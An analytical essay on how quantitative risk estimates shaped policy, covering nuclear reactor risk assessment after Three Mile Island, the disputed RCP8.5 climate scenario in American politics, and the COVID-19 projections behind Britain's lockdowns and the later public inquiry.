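On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators mistakenly believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, little radioactivity escaped, and the accident killed nobody at the time.

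Wellock credits Rasmussen's team with "prophetically identifying key safety weaknesses" behind the Three Mile Island accident. The team had concluded that unplanned shutdowns, small leaks of cooling water and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and the accident involved all three. Six months before the accident, the Lewis panel had complained that the NRC was giving these dangers too little attention in its research and regulation.

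"Prophetically" still overstates what the team foresaw. They had not analysed a reactor from the company that built the one at Three Mile Island, or predicted the particular sequence of events there. Their trees made some allowance for operators' mistakes, but the panel had warned that operators could make an accident much worse in ways that were hard to analyse. The operators at Three Mile Island made this kind of mistake when they turned down emergency pumps that were working properly.

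The accident also counted against the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors of this general type had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt in 500 reactor-years was about 2.5 per cent. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, one in 4,000, it was about 12 per cent. One accident cannot refute a probability, but it supported von Hippel's caution. The study did better on the consequences, because the team had expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody and do little damage outside the plant.

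No other commercial power reactor in the United States has had a core melt since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. One melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years is four times the rate the 1975 estimate implies, a difference that chance could easily explain. But this record is a weak test of the estimate, because the NRC ordered many changes to equipment and training after the accident, which made plants safer in the later reactor-years.

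### How the method came back

Three Mile Island gave regulators a strong reason to take small failures and operators' mistakes more seriously, and the trees were the best tool they had for finding dangerous combinations of them. Engineers now called the approach probabilistic risk assessment. In 1988 the NRC asked every company with a nuclear plant to search it for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used this method.

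The NRC also commissioned a five-plant successor to Rasmussen's study and was more careful with it. When a draft appeared in 1989, the NRC ordered a peer review because it considered the study's credibility "of critical importance" to its policy on severe accidents. The NRC acknowledged in the new study that shared causes had been "less well recognized" in 1975. The study's chart of results carried a warning to be cautious about any estimate below one accident in 100,000 reactor-years.

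In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy statement that called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulation, as far as the methods and data allowed. The assessments were meant to supplement the older engineering rules, which require safety margins and several layers of protection however small the calculated risk. The NRC says probabilities now play "a major role" in its work, alongside engineers' judgement.

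The Lewis panel had largely recommended this in 1978. A regulator deciding which of two valves to inspect first can learn a lot from calculated probabilities even if both are too low, provided they are too low by similar amounts. The same error makes a comparison between reactors and lightning misleading, because the lightning figures come from counting deaths and don't share the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised the industry's safety record, accepts in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that analysts can use such studies to judge how serious a real fault was, such as a broken emergency pump.

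The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) is much less happy with the assumptions. It objects that risk assessments treat ageing as harmless, although worn materials have killed four workers. It also objects that they treat the steel vessel around the core as unbreakable, although the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had to close because its vessel had become brittle. And it thinks they assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. These faults would make reactors look safer than they are and could mislead a regulator about which parts to worry about.

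Failures that share a cause remain the hardest to estimate. The Lewis panel had listed the main causes, including fires, earthquakes and tsunamis, and advised engineers to protect plants against each one directly because nobody could be sure of having calculated all their effects. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled most of its emergency generators at once, and three reactor cores melted.

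## A high-emissions climate scenario in American policy

The energy modellers who published the climate scenario RCP8.5 in 2011 did not give it a probability, as Norman Rasmussen's team had done for the reactor accidents it analysed. They described a century in which greenhouse gas emissions kept rising and no government tried to stop them. American agencies later used the scenario to estimate what climate change would cost the country, and President Donald Trump criticised them for this in an executive order in May 2025. A year later, after climate scientists had dropped the scenario, he said that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong.

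The dispute mixes up three claims. Most climate scientists now accept that RCP8.5 is unlikely, and the claim that agencies presented it as likely is partly true. Neither implies that climate projections in general are unreliable, though Trump and his officials have cited RCP8.5 as proof that they are.

### What the modellers assumed

RCP8.5 is one of four "representative concentration pathways", which researchers chose to represent the range of published scenarios and to give different climate models the same inputs. The number is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Radiative forcing measures how far human emissions have upset the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. The other three pathways reach 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0.

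*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) assumed that the world's population would grow to about 12 billion by 2100, incomes would rise fairly slowly and technology would improve only modestly. This large population would therefore need a lot of energy and, without climate policy, would get much of it from coal. The IPCC's 2013 report projected that such emissions would warm the world by about 4.3 °C by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C.

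A scenario this strong is useful to climate modellers even if nobody expects it to happen. Simulated weather varies by chance from one run of a model to the next, and a large change is easier to pick out from this variation. Suppose a region's simulated rainfall differs by about 10 per cent between runs. Averaging n runs reduces the chance variation to

10 / √n per cent

To keep that variation to no more than half the size of the change in rainfall, a modeller needs 4 runs if the change is 10 per cent and 16 if it is 5 per cent. Halving the change therefore quadruples the computing. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, expect to need more runs for their low-emissions scenarios because the changes are smaller.

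### From upper bound to "business as usual"

Riahi and colleagues subtitled their paper "A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions" and called RCP8.5 the upper bound of the four pathways. They also called it a "baseline", a word modellers use for a scenario without climate policy but most other people take to mean where things are heading anyway.

McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, put RCP8.5 at roughly the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available in 2011, so about nine in ten had lower emissions. This percentile ranks RCP8.5 among the scenarios that researchers had chosen to publish, so it does not mean that RCP8.5 had a one in ten chance of coming true.

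Some researchers began to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual". *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather 2019) reports that by 2019 a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts focused on RCP8.5, and that people often used that label. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped develop the pathways, calls the label incorrect and says RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome.

The label was easier to believe in 2011 than it is now. Over the previous ten years, global emissions had risen by 30 per cent and coal use by nearly 50 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year. Critics later objected that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which is about 1.8 per cent a year over 90 years, less than half the recent rate. The better objection is that this growth had to continue for the whole century, even though coal might become too hard to extract and other energy might become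 cheaper.

Many scientists who used the scenario seem not to have known what it assumed about coal. In Guided Civic Revival's *Thank you for your attention to this (RCP8.5) matter*, a researcher who has written on the subject with Roger Pielke Jr. recalls that fisheries scientists were surprised whenever he explained the assumption to them. He thinks most of the misuse was innocent, because people who study climate impacts tend to use ready-made scenarios.

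### What American agencies did with it

A 1990 law requires the federal government to assess the effects of climate change on the United States every few years. The Fourth National Climate Assessment, whose main volume on impacts appeared in November 2018, used RCP8.5 as its "higher" scenario and RCP4.5 as its "lower" one. It gave the projected damage for 2090 under RCP8.5 and the percentage of that damage that RCP4.5 would avoid, so readers can calculate the damage under RCP4.5 as well.

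| Damage in the United States in 2090 | RCP8.5 | RCP4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost working hours | $155 billion | about $80 billion |
| Deaths from extreme temperatures | $141 billion | about $60 billion |
| Coastal property | $118 billion | about $92 billion |

Compared with the lower scenario, the higher one more than doubles the estimated cost of deaths from extreme temperatures but adds less than a third to the estimated damage to coastal property. Publishing results for both was good practice, and "higher" was an accurate name. The summary was less carefully worded because it tied losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to "continued growth in emissions at historic rates", which means business as usual.

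When the assessment came out, President Trump told reporters he did not believe it. The White House complained that the assessment relied largely on the most extreme scenario. That was a reasonable criticism of the headline figures, though the report also gave lower ones.

### The dispute among scientists

By then specialists had begun to object. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia argued that the "return to coal" in RCP8.5 was exceptionally unlikely. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Nature* in January 2020. They accepted that RCP8.5 was useful for exploring extreme risks but wanted researchers to stop treating it as the default picture of a world without new climate policy.

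Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the total in RCP8.5. They also argued that RCP8.5 best matched the emissions expected up to the middle of the century under existing and announced policies. Totals matter because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that warming depends mainly on how much people have emitted altogether.

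A good match so far, however, is weak evidence that a scenario will be right about 2100. Suppose emissions are 40 billion tonnes a year in 2020. If they stay at that level, they will total 3,200 billion tonnes by 2100. If they rise steadily to 100 billion tonnes a year by 2100, they will total 5,600 billion, or 75 per cent more. Actual emissions have grown much more slowly since the early 2010s, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

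A stronger defence of using RCP8.5 is that governments should study severe outcomes even if they are unlikely. Van Vuuren told the Associated Press that he lives in the Netherlands, which could flood, and would not want his government to look only at its best guess. Warming could also release more carbon dioxide and methane from nature than modellers assumed, so even lower human emissions would cause more warming than they projected. These are good reasons to study a very warm world, but they do not make RCP8.5 the expected result of doing nothing to limit emissions.

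Scientists still disagree about whether the scenario was ever plausible. Nine of the ten interviewed for AP's *FACT FOCUS* (2026) thought it was unlikely but plausible in 2011, and that cheap wind and solar power had since made it implausible. A researcher at Guided Civic Revival thinks it was always implausible because it assumed too much coal use, and that colleagues who give all the credit to technology and policy are trying to save face.

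The disagreement matters because governments can also claim credit for the scenario's retirement. The German environment ministry took it as proof that climate policy works, according to a Bloomberg report published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *Учените отхвърлят най-мрачния климатичен сценарий*. This treats RCP8.5 as a self-defeating forecast, which only makes sense if the world had been heading for it. Policy did help make wind and solar power cheaper, but if Ritchie was right about the coal, some of the gap between RCP8.5 and actual emissions would exist without it.

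### The executive order

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 May 2025, lists the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 among several cases in which agencies had used or promoted science "in a highly misleading manner". According to the order, the scenario assumes coal use by the end of the century that exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves, and scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

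Both statements are fair. But Trump accused the agencies only of using RCP8.5 to assess a "higher" warming scenario, which is an accurate description of it. He gave no example of an agency calling it likely, although he could have quoted the summary that his first administration published in 2018.

The order requires federal employees to be open about how likely their scenarios are and to state a model's important assumptions when they publish its results. If the 2018 summary had followed these rules, readers would have known which scenario produced the largest losses and how much coal it assumed. Agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only if the law requires it or the scenario is relevant to the decision. Trump cited as precedent a court ruling against the National Marine Fisheries Service, which had restricted lobster fishing based on a worst-case projection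 for right whales that the agency itself thought was probably wrong.

Scientists objected mainly to how the order would be enforced. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee, generally a political one, to oversee complaints about violations and the correction of scientific information. The appointee does not have to consult scientists and can refer employees for discipline. More than 6,000 scientists, academics and doctors signed a letter of protest, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump moves to rewrite the rules of science — literally*. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) notes that the order also cancelled Biden-era integrity policies meant to reduce political interference.

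Supporters saw the executive order as a long-overdue response to the large number of published findings that other researchers cannot reproduce. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, called the order a "sea-change in national policy". Its rules would make it harder to mislabel a scenario, but an appointee who dislikes a result could use the rule about unlikely scenarios against almost any severe one. The protesters therefore had good reason to worry about legitimacy, even if they agreed with everything the order said about coal.

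### The endangerment finding

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Such a finding obliges the agency to regulate, as Jonathan Adler had pointed out. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the finding, drawing on a report that the Department of Energy had commissioned from five scientists sceptical of mainstream climate research. Among many other things, the scientists criticised the widespread use of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario.

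In a factcheck, Carbon Brief counted more than 100 false or misleading claims in that report. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the evidence separately and concluded in September 2025 that the case for the 2009 finding had strengthened.

The criticism of RCP8.5 was a poor argument against the endangerment finding. The EPA based the finding on older scenarios, two years before Riahi and colleagues published their paper, and greenhouse gases can endanger people at much less than 4 °C of warming. When the EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026, it relied on a narrower reading of its powers under the Clean Air Act, not on the science. Doubts about RCP8.5 helped officials make their case in public, but those doubts cannot have been necessary to the legal decision.

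### The scenarios that replaced it

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues published seven scenarios for the next round of climate modeling, which will inform the IPCC's seventh assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the 2017 successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends.

In the new "High" scenario, governments abandon existing climate policies, and by 2100 the world emits about a third more than it does today. McSweeney and colleagues put its warming in 2100 at about 3.3 °C, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4 °C. None of the seven new scenarios keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. The lowest peaks at about 1.7 °C, which is higher than the lowest in the previous set.

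The middle scenarios are closer to what governments are doing. If every country keeps its current pledges and continues with similar efforts, there is a 66 per cent chance of limiting warming to 2.6 °C by 2100, according to a 2026 United Nations report described in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution Is 'Trump's Real*. The UN report's lead author expects recent American policy changes to add about a tenth of a degree.

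American agencies may find the new set of scenarios hard to use because Trump's order calls for them to state how likely each scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to give probabilities because calculating them requires judgements on which scientists disagree. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and admit that the future might fall outside their range, but they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in the middle. Even if an official carefully reported all of this, an opponent could still call the High scenario "highly unlikely" and ask for its removal.

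Nine years passed between Ritchie's criticism and the new set of scenarios. *How Science Got Lost*, an essay from CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, suggests that scientists were slow to correct the label because doing so looked like helping climate sceptics. This is plausible, but the essay offers it as a suspicion, and the production schedule explains part of the delay. Modelling centres agree on new scenarios only every six to eight years. In the previous round, turning the emissions data into finished climate simulations took from 2015 to 2020, and studies of the effects on crops or cities could not start until then.

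### From one scenario to all projections

| Claim | What would test it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 is unlikely | Trends in emissions, coal and energy costs | True today; scientists dispute how plausible it was in 2011 |
| Agencies presented it as likely | The wording of their reports | Partly true of the 2018 summary; clearer in some research papers |
| Climate projections in general are unreliable | Past projections compared with actual warming, after allowing for actual emissions | RCP8.5's retirement is not evidence for it |

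The third claim must be tested separately because RCP8.5 was a scenario, not a forecast. Hausfather and three colleagues ran such a test in a 2020 study of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Hausfather was both a leading critic of RCP8.5 and a defender of climate models in 2020, and in 2026 he helped write Carbon Brief's rebuttal of Trump.

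On 16 May 2026, Trump wrote that "the United Nations TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that it had neither written the April paper nor owned the scenarios. This was accurate, but its reports had relied on RCP8.5 for a decade and had given the scenario much of its standing. Trump's claim also drew on the IPCC's authority, since an admission of error by the IPCC sounds far more damaging than a routine update by some forty modellers. When FactCheck.org asked the White House whether he meant that climate change was not a serious problem, a spokeswoman responded by attacking "bogus 'climate change' claims" in general, according to *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026).

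In November, after the COP31 climate summit had failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that scientists had withdrawn their most extreme assumptions and projections, as Dir.bg's *Тръмп* reports. His claim loosely described a real event. Within a day, Trump posted that the IPCC had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" his opponents' climate science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) explains that the IPCC had not done this.

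The criticism of RCP8.5 cannot have caused Trump's distrust, because he had called global warming a hoax years before the scenario became controversial. In September 2025, seven months before the scenario's replacement, he told the UN General Assembly that "all of these predictions" had been wrong, according to Fox News' *Trump celebrates after UN climate committee moves away from its most extreme*. The criticism gave him a better argument for what he already believed, and may have done the same for many of his supporters.

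It is much harder to tell whether it changed anyone else's mind. CSPO cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 88 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans had confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. But Pew asked about scientists in general, and did so before Trump signed the order, so the order cannot have caused the gap. Researchers could test the effect by asking the same people about climate projections before and after they learn that scientists have dropped RCP8.5. They could also vary who delivers the news, because people may draw different conclusions if they hear it from Hausfather rather than the president.

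The philosopher Eric Winsberg is more concerned with whether such projections deserve trust. In *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration* (2026), he argues that public funders push researchers in health, farming and fisheries to include climate projections that climate science cannot reliably supply. Global models are most reliable over many decades and whole continents, but funders often ask about one district over the next 10 or 20 years, when natural variation can hide the effect of emissions. Researchers who need the grant use whatever projection they can find, and readers may mistake its precision for accuracy.

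One of Winsberg's examples is a Canadian study of whether air filters would prevent childhood asthma. The researchers needed to know how wildfire smoke would change in each of nearly 300 districts over about 13 years. Nobody could tell them, so they adapted an American study and assumed an increase of 5.5 per cent, with a range from zero to 11 per cent. Winsberg considers them unusually open about this, but he still worries that building more smoke into a model makes the increase look inevitable, when deliberately burning undergrowth might prevent some of it.

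In another example, researchers in New Zealand projected that up to nine native species of freshwater fish could face extinction or come close to it under RCP8.5. They spent almost four pages on the limits of their work, but their charts gave the impression that they knew in detail how each species would fare under each pathway. A minister with little time would probably look at the charts rather than read the limitations.

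Winsberg's examples show how a projection can gain undeserved authority even when everyone involved acts for sensible reasons, but they do not show that the public noticed. He suggests that recent changes to American science funding are partly an over-reaction to these problems and the resulting loss of trust, but he does not test this. His remedy also differs from Trump's. He wants funders to stop demanding projections that nobody can make well, and to pay climate scientists to produce ones that other researchers can use.

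## Epidemic models and the British response to COVID-19

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. A week later the government ordered people to stay at home. In October 2020 it announced another lockdown for England, citing a projection of up to 4,000 deaths a day. In November 2025 a public inquiry wrote that modelling had "established" that an earlier first lockdown would have prevented about 23,000 deaths.

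The 510,000 figure was a projection, the 4,000 came from a worst case that officials used for planning, and the 23,000 was a counterfactual estimate, so none of them was a forecast. Much of the argument about them arose because ministers, critics or the inquiry treated them as more certain than they were.

### What Report 9 calculated

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a computer model written to plan for pandemic influenza. Most people call the paper Report 9, after its number in the team's series on the virus.

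The team used census data to give each simulated person in the model a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. Infected people could pass the virus to those they lived, studied or worked with, or to others nearby. About a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. To represent a policy such as closing schools, the team cut some of these contacts and increased others, because children at home see more of their families.

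The projected number of deaths depended mainly on two assumptions. Each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, a number epidemiologists call R₀, and 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. With an R₀ of 2.4, the virus eventually infected 81 per cent of the population. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so a rough version of the calculation is

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000

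The full simulation projected 510,000 deaths. When the team varied R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6, the total ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. The team was much less sure of the death rate, which it put between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent. In the rough calculation, that uncertainty alone gives a total anywhere from about 210,000 to 740,000, but Report 9 gave no such range for its headline figure. The death rate was also an average across age groups, for which the estimates ran from 0.002 per cent for infected children under 10 to 9.3 per cent for infected people over 80.

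The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that the government took no measures and that people did not change their behaviour of their own accord, which the paper called unlikely. These assumptions raised the estimate, but leaving out any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals lowered it.

The team then compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic while immunity built up, with suppression, which would shrink it by bringing the average number of people each case infected below one.

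| Response | Projected deaths in Great Britain | Peak need for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | About 250,000 | About 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation and quarantine throughout, with general distancing and school closures switched on and off for two years | 8,700 to 39,000 | Within capacity |

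Suppression looked far better, but in the model infections rose again whenever the restrictions ended. Distancing and school closures would be needed about three-quarters of the time until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more. Ferguson and colleagues warned of "enormous social and economic costs", which they did not try to estimate, and said it was not at all certain that suppression would work in the long run.

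### Its part in the lockdown

On 16 March, the day Report 9 appeared, the government asked people to isolate themselves when ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. The mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March. Publication came too late to explain the first measures, but officials had already seen the results. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their work had informed British policy "in the last weeks".

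They also explained that, until a few days earlier, planners had assumed patients would need half as much intensive care as the team now expected. New data from Italy and Britain had raised the estimate, and the National Health Service (NHS) had become surer of how many extra beds it could provide. The case against mitigation therefore depended heavily on hospital capacity, although the estimate of 510,000 deaths became more famous.

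Report 9 probably helped to convince officials that slowing the epidemic would not be enough, but it is harder to credit the report with the legal order to stay at home. The model specified how far people reduced their contacts, regardless of whether they did so because of advice or the law. The team described their strictest package as short of "a complete lockdown", which would also stop people from going to work. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the governments of all four British nations received "clear and compelling advice" to impose a mandatory lockdown, which suggests that ministers were not relying on one paper.

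On its web page for *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, the government described the paper as the best assessment of the evidence at the time, but asked readers to view it in that context.

### The code and the critics

The team later made the model's code public. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon also released files, in *CovidSim Report 9*, for reproducing the paper's results. These received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent checker reruns a paper's code. The certificate is good evidence that the program produced the published tables, but it cannot show that the assumptions were right, because a program with wrong assumptions can also reproduce its results.

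The Report 9 team had tested its assumptions and found that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed when R₀ varied between 2.0 and 2.6 or the death rate between 0.25 and 1 per cent. Like the 1975 reactor study, the report was a better guide to which option was safer than to how many people would die.

The most important technical criticism is that the model made people too similar. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that people who meet many others, or who catch the virus easily, tend to become infected early. Those who remain are harder to infect, so the epidemic runs out sooner than it would in a population of identical people. Under a simple model, the share of people eventually infected, x, satisfies

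x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1)R₀x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

where λ measures how much people vary and approaches 1 when they are all alike. Wood and colleagues put λ at about 1.2 for the models that advised the British government, which allowed only for differences between age groups. They cite an estimate of 2.9 for England and Scotland.

With R₀ at 2.4, a λ of 1.2 leads to 80 per cent of the population being infected, very close to the figure in Report 9. A λ of 2.9 leads to 44 per cent. If the same proportion of infected people died, the projection would fall from 510,000 deaths to about 280,000. Report 9 allowed some people to be more infectious than others, but variation in infectiousness does not have the same effect, because it does not remove the most easily infected people first.

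This is a serious objection to the number, and Wood and colleagues reasonably complain of "spurious precision" when modellers leave out a factor they know would lower the estimate. It weakens the argument for suppression less, because even if variation between people had also halved the peak of the mitigated epidemic, hospitals would still have needed about four times the intensive care they could provide.

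The critics also object that modellers ignored infections caught in hospital, which closing schools does not prevent. In a Wuhan study from early February 2020, 41 per cent of cases were suspected to be hospital infections, and in Scotland such infections later peaked at around 60 per cent of serious cases.

They also argue, more broadly, that a full lockdown may not have been necessary. They accept that it would reduce infections. But governments order lockdowns as a last resort, while cases or deaths are still rising, so a lockdown will come just before the fall even if earlier measures have already begun to work. Report 9 noted that a measure takes two to three weeks to affect hospital figures. Simon Wood's 2020 reconstruction put the peak of new infections in Britain well before 23 March. A much-cited study by Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that new infections surged until the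 lockdown, but Wood's team thinks this result came from assuming that the virus spread at a constant rate throughout the lockdown. The inquiry rejected the view that the lockdown was a mistake, and concluded that without it the growth in infections would have led to an unacceptable loss of life.

Wood and colleagues also tried to compare costs and benefits. They subtracted recorded deaths from half a million and got about 300,000 lives potentially saved. At ten years each, that is 3 million years of life. They put the cost at £1 trillion or more, which is over £300,000 per year of life. The NHS normally pays for a new drug only if it costs less than about £30,000 per year of life gained.

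The number of lives at stake could have exceeded the 300,000 that Wood's team treats as an upper limit, because the estimate of 510,000 deaths left out those caused by overwhelmed hospitals and the death rate could have been higher than 0.9 per cent. The cost of lockdown is equally uncertain. Frightened people would have stayed away from shops and restaurants without being told to, so a pandemic with no lockdown would also have been expensive, as Wood's team partly acknowledges. The team has a stronger case when it complains that officials put much less effort into estimating the harm from restrictions. A government report of July 2020 that tried to measure this harm did not quantify any effects more than five years ahead.

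The later death toll cannot show whether the projection of 510,000 deaths was right, because the projection may have helped prompt the measures that kept deaths below it. By the critics' count, Britain had recorded roughly 200,000 deaths by May 2023, well above the highest total in Report 9's suppression tables, 120,000 over two years. But the government never followed the rules that Report 9 simulated for switching restrictions on and off, and later variants of the virus spread more easily than the original.

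### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced new restrictions for England at a press conference where his advisers showed several projections. In one, deaths could reach 4,000 a day without further action. Many Conservative MPs called that projection alarmist, according to The Independent's *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*.

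Officials use a reasonable worst-case scenario for planning, such as deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. The scenario should be worse than what they expect, because running out of beds is more harmful than having some empty. Because it is deliberately pessimistic, it is a poor argument for a lockdown unless the audience knows how unlikely it is. The public could not find out how unlikely it was, because the government had not published the data and assumptions behind it.

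The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics in Britain, criticised this secrecy. Its director general, Ed Humpherson, wrote to the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, that the lack of timely information could "confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics". Vallance told a parliamentary committee that he regretted any public concern the presentation had caused.

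Johnson defended the use of the data but acknowledged that "projections vary widely" and that he had to make a "political judgment". He called the numbers of deaths and people in hospital "irrefutable". Under attack, he relied less on the projections and more on his own judgement and on counts, whereas from Porter's account one would expect an official in that position to rely more heavily on the calculation.

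Deaths in the United Kingdom peaked at well over 1,000 a day in January 2021, but restrictions were in force by then, so this did not test the scenario. Humpherson (2023) told the inquiry that his office, the regulator, has no formal role in auditing models or judging their predictions. It comments only when officials present a model's results without enough context, so its view of a presentation does not depend on whether the projection is good.

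Humpherson's office investigated 347 cases about health data or deaths between April 2020 and March 2022. In December 2021 the health secretary told Parliament that about 200,000 people a day were catching the virus, while the government's website showed around 45,000 cases. The larger number was a model's estimate of all infections with the new Omicron variant, and the smaller one counted positive tests. Both could be right, but people who heard only the statement in Parliament could not have known the difference. Officials at the health agency later told him that such confusion could have delayed public support for their message.

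### How an estimate became "established"

On 20 November 2025, the inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decisions during the pandemic. It found that governments had done "too little, too late" and that the mandatory lockdown should have begun a week earlier. The executive summary claimed that modelling had "established" that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

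The 48 per cent came from evidence given by Neil Ferguson, the lead author of Report 9, and from a paper by Knock and colleagues. The inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the model's estimate of deaths from the actual number. The figures imply that about 48,000 people died in that period and about 25,000 would have died anyway.

No model can establish what a figure would have been under different conditions. The inquiry's main report was worded most carefully, followed by its press release and then its summary.

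| Document | How it described the 23,000 |
|---|---|
| Main report, about 800 pages | It is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to this reduction |
| Press release | Modelling "shows" that there "would have been" this many fewer deaths |
| Executive summary | Modelling has "established" that deaths "would have been reduced" |

In February 2026, after a complaint about the summary, the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry. It offered advice because it had no statutory power over the inquiry's report. It objected that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how much confidence the model justified.

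The summary also wrongly attributed the whole reduction in deaths to the mandatory lockdown of 23 March. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. Knock and colleagues had not set out the scenario explicitly, so the inquiry's staff could easily have misunderstood it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people catch the virus in the week before 9 March. Weekly infections double if nobody does anything, stay level under voluntary measures and halve under a lockdown.

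| | Week from 9 March | Week from 16 March | Week from 23 March | All later weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Only the lockdown starts a week earlier | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| The lockdown and voluntary measures both start a week earlier | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 200 |

Moving the lockdown alone prevents 200 infections, and moving both prevents 400. Crediting the lockdown with all 400 would overstate its effect by a factor of two. The real proportions could be very different, and neither the regulator nor the inquiry published an estimate of them. If voluntary measures were as effective as Wood and colleagues suspect, much of the 23,000 would be due to them. The summary had therefore obscured the distinction that the lockdown's critics were arguing about.

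The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied on 19 February. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), he accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and blamed the wording on condensing a very long report. He promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries and said that the inquiry would publish his letter beside the report. He conceded much less about the misdescribed scenario, noting that the paper had not made the scenario clear and writing that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position".

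Connah was right that Hallett's conclusion did not depend on one model. She relied on a consensus in the evidence she heard that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and in the invented example an earlier lockdown still prevents a third of infections without any change to the voluntary measures. But the misdescription changes what the 23,000 means. Correctly described, the figure might even fit better with her finding that earlier restrictions could have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The agreement among witnesses is also weaker support than it appears if some of them based their views on the same modelling.

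The regulator's letter came three months after the press reported the number, and the reply offered no corrected figure. People who remember the 23,000 probably remember it as the number of deaths caused by locking down late. The estimate gained authority from an official body that was trying to hold the government to account, which shows that caveats can disappear even when no minister is using a figure to defend a policy.

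### Experiments on public trust

No one appears to have measured how these three numbers changed British opinion. The best experimental evidence comes from the United States, where researchers showed people different messages and compared their answers.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) describes five survey experiments run in May and June 2020 with more than 6,000 Americans. In one, some participants read that Democratic governors had questioned the accuracy of COVID-19 models, and others read that Republican governors had. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) reports that the Democrats' criticism reduced support for science. The Republicans' criticism had little effect overall, but among Democratic participants it seemed to increase support for both science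 and the models.

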